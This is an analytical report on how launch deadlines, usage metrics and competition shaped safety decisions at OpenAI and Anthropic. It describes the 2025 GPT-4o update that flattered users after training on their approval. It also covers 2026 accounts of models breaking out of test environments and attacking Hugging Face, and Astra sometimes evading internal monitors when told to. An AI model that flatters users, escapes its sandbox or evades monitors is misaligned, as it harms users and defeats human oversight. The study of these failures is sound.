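|---|---|
| Tests before, during and after training | OpenAI reports tests throughout development and a final round before launch |
| A rating of medium or lower | OpenAI rated the model medium, because of persuasion |
| Advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The group gave advice but had limited time to analyse the results |
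| A final decision by company leaders | The same leaders had already set the launch date |
| Independent audits, as often as the group, leaders or board chose | Two outside organisations tested the model after its launch |

By OpenAI's account, the company followed all of these rules, like the invented company whose staff run all 50 safety checks in three nights. If the tests were unfinished, it is less clear whether OpenAI complied. A rating should mean little without the tests behind it, but the framework did not require every test to be complete, or anyone to verify the results, before leaders could act on a preliminary rating.

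The most serious possible breach concerns persuasion. Kahn and colleagues' source said that a safety researcher discovered after the launch that GPT-4o might rate "high" on persuasion, which would have barred its release. OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that medium was the right rating. Its published results support the medium rating. Articles and chatbots made with GPT-4o changed people's political opinions no more than professional human writing did overall, and did better in only three of twelve comparisons. A high rating required far more persuasive power, that of a "country-wide change agent".

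However, these are OpenAI's own results, and the framework called its thresholds speculative. The dispute also shows a drawback of haste. When two tests give conflicting results, someone needs time to find out which one is wrong, and here the conflict apparently arose only after OpenAI had released the model to the public.

The evidence fits hurried testing that OpenAI completed, or nearly completed, better than it fits misconduct. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, told The Washington Post that outsiders have "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their own safety policies. His point applies to the week in May, because everyone who knew whether the tests were finished worked for OpenAI or spoke anonymously.

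### What a shorter test can miss

Nobody has published a comparison with a longer round of tests on the same model, so it is unclear whether the deadline made the tests worse. The later outside assessments largely agreed with OpenAI. METR, which measures how well AI systems can act on their own, ran GPT-4o on 86 long tasks and found no significant improvement over the earlier GPT-4. Apollo Research thought it unlikely that the model could scheme against its developers with catastrophic results.

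GPT-4o was therefore probably as safe as the hurried tests suggested, at least for those risks. But employees had expected it to pass, and a test can be right about a fairly weak model and still be too short to catch a dangerous one. OpenAI also pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. This is good evidence against common problems, but a rare catastrophe would probably not have happened within a few months even if the risk was unacceptably high.

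After the launch, Held said that OpenAI would allow more time in future. The preparedness representative recalled the team's reaction as "Let's not do it again." In September 2024, the company released a preview of its reasoning model, o1. According to Kahn and colleagues, some staff thought o1 was not safe enough to release, and chief executive Sam Altman pushed for a fast launch to impress investors. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, responded that o1 had gone through rigorous evaluation.

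In April 2025 the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that testers feared the company was rushing out its technology without sufficient safeguards. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that testers now had days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless". The Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also said the tests had become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

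Asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to its Preparedness Framework, which the company revised that month. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* argues that the company needs "scalable evaluations" because it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new round of training. There, OpenAI explains why it wants quicker tests but does not deny that testers have less time.

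Quicker tests need not be worse if computers do more of the work. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one test conversation out of 10,000, on average. The chance that testers see it at least once depends on how many conversations they can run:

| Length of the test | Chance at 2,000 conversations a day | Chance at 20,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 45% | 99.8% |
| 7 days | 75% | Over 99.9% |
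| 30 days | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

In this example, automation makes testing ten times faster, so testers can learn as much in three days as they once did in thirty. This depends on recognising the dangerous behaviour when it appears, which is harder for an automated test if nobody anticipated that behaviour.

Some tests also can't go much faster because they involve people. To measure how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 participants and asked for their opinions again a week later, which can't fit into a one-week round of tests. OpenAI had time for the study because it delayed the voice features for further safety work.

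The 2025 report is therefore good evidence that testing time fell a great deal, but weaker evidence about how much safety suffered. Automation could explain much of the fall in time, but not why people close to the process thought the tests had become less thorough. The six months for GPT-4 may have included fixing problems as well as finding them, which would exaggerate the contrast.

### The security warnings of 2026

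The clearest evidence that a release date affected a safety decision comes from a New York Times story of 29 September 2026, reprinted in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). It reports that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests meant to measure the models' abilities and to secure them. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures as a result.

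OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously, has channels for reporting them and acts promptly when outside researchers report a flaw. According to 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), he also accepted that the company needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had already paused training for two weeks after the attack. OpenAI can evidently accept delays, but in this case it did so only after the damage had occurred.

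The employees' warning is well documented, because The New York Times saw the messages in which they gave it. The claim that nothing changed afterwards relies on the accounts of the employees, whom the newspaper did not name. The newspaper's word "ignored" is slightly unfair, because the executives did reply. They gave the release date as their reason at the time, before there was a scandal to explain, which makes this stronger evidence about deadlines than the GPT-4o case. At Wells Fargo, by contrast, most of the employees who blamed sales pressure did so after the bank had caught them.

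The deadline did not necessarily cause the attacks. Better monitoring might have detected the models' behaviour without stopping it, and the warnings may have been about weaknesses that played no part in the attacks. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems. Those companies have launch dates too, so deadline pressure could still be a cause, but their disclosures suggest that the problem was not limited to OpenAI's executives.

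Poor security at OpenAI may also predate the pressure of any recent launch. Some staff raised concerns about it before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Outside researchers told The New York Times that they had recently found flaws that exposed employees' messages and ChatGPT users' conversations, and that OpenAI at first ignored their reports. If executives gave security a low priority in general, they might have turned down the two employees' request even with a later release date.

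It is harder to tell here than in 2024 whether the executives broke a written rule. According to OpenAI's summary of its revised framework, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and only a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The two employees were worried about the development stage, so the answer depends largely on whether the models had reached the "Critical" level.

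One definition of that level requires a model to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), it is unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough to count. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the attack, called it unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review, but its framework was too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company had broken it.

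### Who can delay a launch

In 2024, OpenAI's leaders both set the launch date and made the final decision on whether the model was safe enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, kept that arrangement. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The group's position is a little like that of Wells Fargo's chief risk officer, who could only advise on the sales goals.

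An executive who is willing to delay launches can still make such a system work, but safety teams then depend on that person's decisions. Kahn and colleagues reported that Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches when safety teams asked for more time, despite objections from commercial staff. In May 2024 she refused a request for more time, and she left the company that autumn.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) first repeated this as fact and then added the company's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, explaining that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw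 its story.

Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks. They disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists, which may depend partly on what counts as a team. For launch dates, it matters more whether somebody still has the job of comparing all the risks and asking for a delay. Jain could do that, and a head of safety may have more influence than the leader of a single team. But specialists who each see one kind of risk may find it harder to notice that the overall schedule is too short.

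David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", it fails to take enough care, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). He saw the problem as the company's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

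Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

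Robinson is a better witness than most because he gave his name and knew both the rules and the launches. But he was giving his own judgement of how much care is enough, and people who leave a company over its culture are unlikely to be a fair sample of its staff. Iterative deployment also has an advantage, since millions of users will find problems that no test before launch would reveal. That is a good argument when failures are small and reversible, but a much weaker one for the catastrophic risks that OpenAI wrote its framework to prevent, because even one failure could do unacceptable harm.

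Robinson wanted safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. Operators in those industries also have launch dates and budgets, but they need a regulator's permission before carrying passengers or starting a reactor. No American regulator had to approve GPT-4o before OpenAI released it.

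## Usage targets and the 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users. In tests, users had liked it and come back to it more often. Some of OpenAI's testers thought something was wrong with it, but the company launched it anyway. A usage goal gives staff a number to raise, as a sales quota does. This case is therefore the closest AI parallel to Wells Fargo, although the published accounts mention no faked figures or bonus tied to the number.

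### The rule against sycophancy

A sycophantic chatbot tells users what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes such a model as exploiting its human raters' quirks to make its answers look better without improving them.

OpenAI had a written rule against flattering users when it released the update. Two weeks earlier, on 11 April, it had issued a new version of its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave. Under the heading "Don't be sycophantic", OpenAI wrote that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". Under the rule, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and people who ask for criticism should get it. In one example, a user wants an opinion on a haiku that doesn't follow the usual 5-7-5 syllable pattern. An answer that praises the poem without mentioning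 the pattern counts as a violation.

The rule was a default that users could explicitly override. The Spec governs the model's answers, not the staff who decide whether to release a model, and OpenAI acknowledged in the Spec that its products did "not yet fully reflect" it. Releasing a flattering model therefore went against the company's stated aims, but it broke no known launch rule, so it was not misconduct on that ground.

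### How user ratings changed the model

OpenAI explained the failure in two post-mortems, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. The second describes how the company trains an update. The model first learns from examples of ideal answers. It then writes its own answers, which OpenAI scores with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer.

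The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user presents a weak business plan, and the model can answer with frank criticism or praise. The criticism scores 8 points on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while the praise scores 5 on the main signal and 9 on user ratings.

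| Weight on user ratings | Score for criticism | Score for praise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 6.6 |

Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight to user ratings would look harmless if staff tested them separately, because criticism would still score higher than praise. With both changes, praise would score higher, and training would push the model towards it.

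### What the tests measured

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the update. The New York Times investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and chose a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare the results. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from the winning version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

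| Check before launch | Result for the update | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat | Generally good | Supported the launch |
| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users | Among the best of the candidates | Could have blocked the launch |
| A/B tests | Users liked it and came back more | Main reason for the launch |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought it felt "slightly off" | Overruled |
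| Sycophancy test | Not part of the launch process | None |

The two sources differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

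Both accounts could be accurate, since OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The difference matters because managers can reasonably overrule a vague unease about tone, but they are much harder to excuse if they overrule a specific warning about behaviour that the Model Spec forbids. OpenAI had a reason to make the warning look vague, and the employees may remember it as clearer than it was.

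By its own account, OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update, despite its good results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B tests were a poor check on this update because OpenAI had trained it partly on users' approval and then tested whether users approved. If people reward flattery, the training encourages it and the tests favor it. Wells Fargo's funding rate had a similar weakness once the bank included it in bankers' bonus plans. A more independent test would be to put each of a set of factual questions to the model twice, with opposite opinions attached, and count how often the answer changed.

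Averages can also hide rare but severe harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. A test on 10,000 typical users would include about seven such people, too few to noticeably affect an average even if the update made all of them worse.

### A fast but partial withdrawal

OpenAI began to release the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

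The episode lasted less than a week, while Wells Fargo kept its sales goals for 12 years after its investigators recommended reconsidering them. OpenAI's quick response suggests that its leaders did not want a model this flattering, regardless of its effect on usage. But this failure was unusually easy to notice, because users could see the flattery and post examples online. A gradual increase in emotional dependence might have drawn few complaints, since the people affected might have been happy with the product.

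OpenAI went back only as far as GG, a version from late March that it described as having "more balanced" behaviour. GG was probably more balanced than HH, but Sam Altman had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI did not want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding, so it left hundreds of millions of people with a model that it knew was somewhat sycophantic.

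### Usage goals and "Code Orange"

OpenAI began tracking ChatGPT's audience closely in early 2023, when it hired a measurement company to count hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the newspaper that this was controversial because some colleagues did not see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure.

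The investigation describes a yardstick but no performance target for the April update. OpenAI did have a target for the year. The Information reported in July 2026 that the company had hoped ChatGPT would have 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that it was about to get there seven months late. It isn't clear when OpenAI set this goal or whether anyone mentioned it when deciding to launch HH.

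The best-documented target came six months after the update. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions, and some users found it cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries quote the line about competition but only paraphrase the goal.

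This target can't have caused a launch the previous April. It is better evidence of what OpenAI did after the failure, when it set a goal for growth despite knowing that an agreeable chatbot could increase usage and harm some users. Staff could have met the goal without making ChatGPT more flattering, for example by making its answers faster or more accurate. But the goal gave them a reason to prefer whichever version brought people back.

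In December, Altman declared a "code red", which Gizmodo describes as one step above code orange. He paused work on advertising and other projects to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman declares a ‘code red’ for ChatGPT as Gemini usage surges*. Research chief Mark Chen said the company uses such declarations to focus effort on one topic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

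OpenAI says it wants "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the newspaper that the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is a fair defence of the measure, since people mostly return to products that help them, but they also return when they have become dependent. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so the finding doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful. But it does mean that OpenAI can't treat a rise in daily use as proof that its users are better off.

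### A misleading metric or a missing test

The April launch can look like an ordinary engineering failure. Willison (2025), a developer, compared OpenAI's second post-mortem to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality. On this view, OpenAI missed a new kind of error because it had no test for it, and the remedy is to add one. The launch process supports this view, since the tests that could stop a release mostly concerned malicious users and none measured sycophancy.

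A researcher identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's own staff had argued in 2020 about Replika, an app that used the company's technology to provide chatbot companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". By April 2025, OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but had not finished its test for it, while it had been measuring daily use for two years. This is an example of the multitask problem, in which people neglect tasks that are hard to measure in favor of those that are easy to count.

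The other reading, that a metric displaced judgement, fits the launch decision better. Experts whose job was to notice problems that didn't show up in the numbers did notice something, and OpenAI admits that it relied on the numbers instead. Their warning may have seemed less decisive at the time than it does in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it has not published how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. If they often did, always following their warnings would have blocked useful improvements.

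The lack of a sycophancy test probably also made managers more likely to follow the metric. A sycophancy score would have given them a second number to weigh against it, when all they had was a feeling. OpenAI's mistake in April therefore looks more like too much trust in a measure than like employees cutting corners to reach a quota. Unlike Wells Fargo's staff, nobody in the published accounts of the update describes a threat or a bonus.

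### New launch rules and lawsuits

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. These rules directly address the April failure, but the company did not say who would make the final decision or how serious a tester's concern had to be to stop a launch. Its earlier promise to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction may help less, because users who depend on ChatGPT can remain satisfied with it for a long time.

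GPT-5 is some evidence of a real change. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations. OpenAI later let users choose a "friendly" personality, after Altman said it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

State governments have since alleged that flattery was a business strategy. A June complaint by the Florida Attorney General (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users "hooked into conversations by any means" because longer use brings in training data and subscriptions. The same month, a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed the company, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable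 users* reports that the investigation covers user engagement, among other subjects.

On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI. They cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to increase engagement and build dependency, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Texas sued separately that month, alleging that the chatbot is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

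These are all allegations, and intent may be the hardest part to prove. The post-mortems support the claim that OpenAI's use of user approval made ChatGPT more flattering, but they describe this as an accident. Florida's complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence of flattery unless someone checks how often "yes" was the wrong answer. OpenAI also withdrew HH within days, so the states can't rely on it alone, and claims about months of harm must concern other versions, such as GG.

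In its reply to the eight states, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders. The reminders are some evidence that the company does not want to prolong conversations by any means, though they may be too weak to change how long people stay. Internal records would be better evidence than either side's public statements, because they could show whether OpenAI's leaders knew that flattery was bringing users back when they chose HH in April, and what they were willing to change to get the extra 5% in October.

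## Competition between AI developers and changes to their safety frameworks

A Wells Fargo banker who couldn't meet a quota honestly could break the bank's code of ethics but had no power to change it. An AI developer's leaders write their own safety framework, so if it would delay a launch while a rival goes ahead, they can lawfully change it instead of breaking it. OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 both changed their frameworks to take account of what rivals might do. These changes don't show that developers revise their rules more often than they break them, because companies announce revisions and have reason to hide breaches.

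### OpenAI's rival-release clause

OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". The framework itself allows this only if OpenAI rigorously confirms the release, judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

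The reasoning is that safeguards on a second model achieve little if anyone can get the same dangerous help from the first. The last condition also keeps OpenAI and its rivals from repeatedly undercutting each other, since OpenAI can't go below the rival it is responding to. But the least careful developer still determines how low OpenAI can go. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards rated 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective. Only the condition on overall risk might prevent this, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

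Critics saw the clause as a sign of worse to come. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn (2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure rather than safety governs the company's decisions. His claim is much broader than the clause, which applies only after a rival's release and which OpenAI does not seem to have used. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall that the company had updated the framework, but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

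The same revision removed persuasion, the subject of the dispute over GPT-4o's rating, from the risks the framework covers. OpenAI said it did this because persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. A safety researcher at another organisation found the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before a launch. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems approach it. The timing is consistent with her concern, but nothing OpenAI has published connects this change to a rival.

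### Anthropic's 2026 revision

In the May 2025 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to restrict the release and further scaling of its models if it could not show that it had the required safeguards. It could use quicker interim measures if they gave the same protection. Otherwise, it would withdraw the model and pause the training of any equally capable model until its security met the standard.

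Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced that general promise with narrower ones:

| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic promises to delay | Whenever it lacks the required safeguards | When it has a clear lead, or when all its close competitors have strong safeguards that it can't yet match |
| What it requires of future models | Specific sets of controls, mostly still unwritten for the higher levels | Company plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone |
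| What it tells the public | Summaries of its assessments | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Neither of the two promises to delay covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and its competitors would not all have strong safeguards. A company would also feel the most pressure to keep going in that situation.

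In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- **Unclear tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out.
- **Slow government action.** Anthropic had hoped that dangerous capabilities would persuade governments to act, but politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
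- **Requirements that no company can meet alone.** It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

The policy itself presents the change as a response to a collective action problem among competing developers. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

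Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would easily meet them. It said this would undermine the policy's spirit, and openly weakening a promise is better than keeping a rule that has no effect. The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Anthropic had already met the only demanding level it had defined in detail, and in earlier versions of the policy it had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Even so, Anthropic was expected to stop under the old policy if it wasn't ready, while under the new one it mostly has to explain why it is continuing.

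By 8 July, Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy. It is hard to tell from the number of revisions whether the policy got weaker. But the company publishes the old versions, so anyone can compare them, whereas Wells Fargo's customers could not check the bank's sales goals in this way.

### Whether stopping alone makes the world less safe

Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer pauses and others don't, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, while the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem, in which all the companies might prefer a slower race but none wants to be the only one that slows down.

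A pause by one AI developer makes the world less safe only if it increases the risk from other developers by more than the risk it removes from the developer's own work. Showing that others will continue is therefore not enough. Suppose a careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and its rival adds 3. If the careful developer pauses and the rival continues as before, the total falls from 4 points to 3. The pause does net harm only if the rival's share rises above 4, perhaps because it hires the careful developer's staff and no longer has a competitor whose safety work it can copy.

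That could happen, but Anthropic gives no estimate in its policy and acknowledges there that the situation "has not yet arisen". Every developer can also think of itself as the careful one. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report if the company relies heavily on competitors' risks to justify going ahead. The report must also analyse those competitors. These requirements make the excuse harder to use casually, but the people who approve it still belong to the organisation that would benefit.

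### Late and missing safety reports

Companies can also fall short of a promise without changing it. In its April 2025 announcement, OpenAI said it would continue to publish safety findings "with each frontier model release". That same week it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in late March 2025 and published a safety summary about three weeks later, saying the first release was experimental. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report in August.

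OpenAI and Google both relied on how they classified their models. A company that decides which models count as "frontier" or "experimental" can release a powerful model to the public without a report and still say it kept its word. Bogen called the delays a pattern and concluded that "voluntary commitments only go so far".

Late reports matter because outsiders can't object to a release on safety grounds until they have seen the evidence, and by then millions of people may be using the model. Pressure to launch is a plausible cause of the delays, since a report takes staff time and brings in no revenue. But none of these companies blamed a competitor, and a company with no rivals might publish its reports late too. Companies that report late may still have run the tests, and none is known to have invented a result.

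### A rule that OpenAI reinterpreted

The clearest allegation of a breach concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its framework required against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also act independently for long periods, according to Fortune (2026). It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model.

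The framework partly supports both sides. Its requirements for a "High" model include these safeguards for large-scale use inside the company and do not mention autonomy. But the accompanying explanation states that such a model could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The Midas Project's reading of the requirement is better, though OpenAI's account of its purpose is reasonable.

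A company can interpret its own rule on the day of a launch instead of breaking or rewriting it. This may be the easiest of the three options, because it requires no board vote and outsiders may not notice. OpenAI's defence became harder to sustain in July, when its models attacked Hugging Face after operating on their own for days. Tyler Johnson, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that the hacking model "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were.

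### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

If competition always overrode safety rules, OpenAI would not have stopped work on its next model, Astra. It did stop some of it. News reports tended to merge several decisions, which OpenAI's own announcements separate:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | After the Hugging Face attack, paused some uses of its models in research; paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks |
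| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was "Critical" for cybersecurity; paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Said its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was "Critical" and that its safeguards were sufficient |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

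OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms the two-week pause and the hold on the large run, and says the new security measures brought "great cost and delays". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows that the pause followed the attack, so it was not simply a result of the framework's "Critical" rating, which OpenAI gave Astra only after the large run had restarted.

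The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a "Critical" model until it had specified safeguards that met a "Critical" standard, but did not define that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, had noted that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to "Critical" models. OpenAI therefore wrote the new controls while it was developing the model, and continued any work that met them. This may satisfy the rule, which required OpenAI to specify safeguards but did not require anyone else to check them.

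OpenAI had also expected, though not promised, to update the framework before any model reached this level. It was still rewriting the framework when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) appeared on 18 August, and two weeks later it assessed Astra against the 2025 definition. As a result, OpenAI decided what the top level required when a finished product was already waiting to be released.

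The episode is still evidence that competition does not always override safety concerns. "Critical" was defined vaguely enough that OpenAI could have argued Astra fell below it, but the company chose the stricter rating. It also accepted higher running costs from new monitoring, which it estimated added roughly 20% to the computing used for the monitored work. But the delay was short, with the release coming 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the attack, and a "Critical" rating may have been useful publicity for the model's abilities.

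Some safety researchers would dispute OpenAI's judgement in releasing Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better behaved than its predecessor but harder to monitor. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, with those monitors as one of several safeguards.

In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September it too had revealed a temporary pause in some advanced training, over concerns about attacks by AI agents, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The pause came six months after Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause. A few weeks are too short to test whether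 a long pause would let a careless rival take the lead, but incidents seem to have influenced both companies at least as much as the wording of their frameworks.

### The Pacing the Frontier petition

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a later open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, puts the number of signatories from OpenAI at 394.

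The petition had support from company leaders as well as staff. Its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman did not sign, but he said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording (Axios, 2026). The petition asked for the means to slow down later rather than an immediate slowdown.

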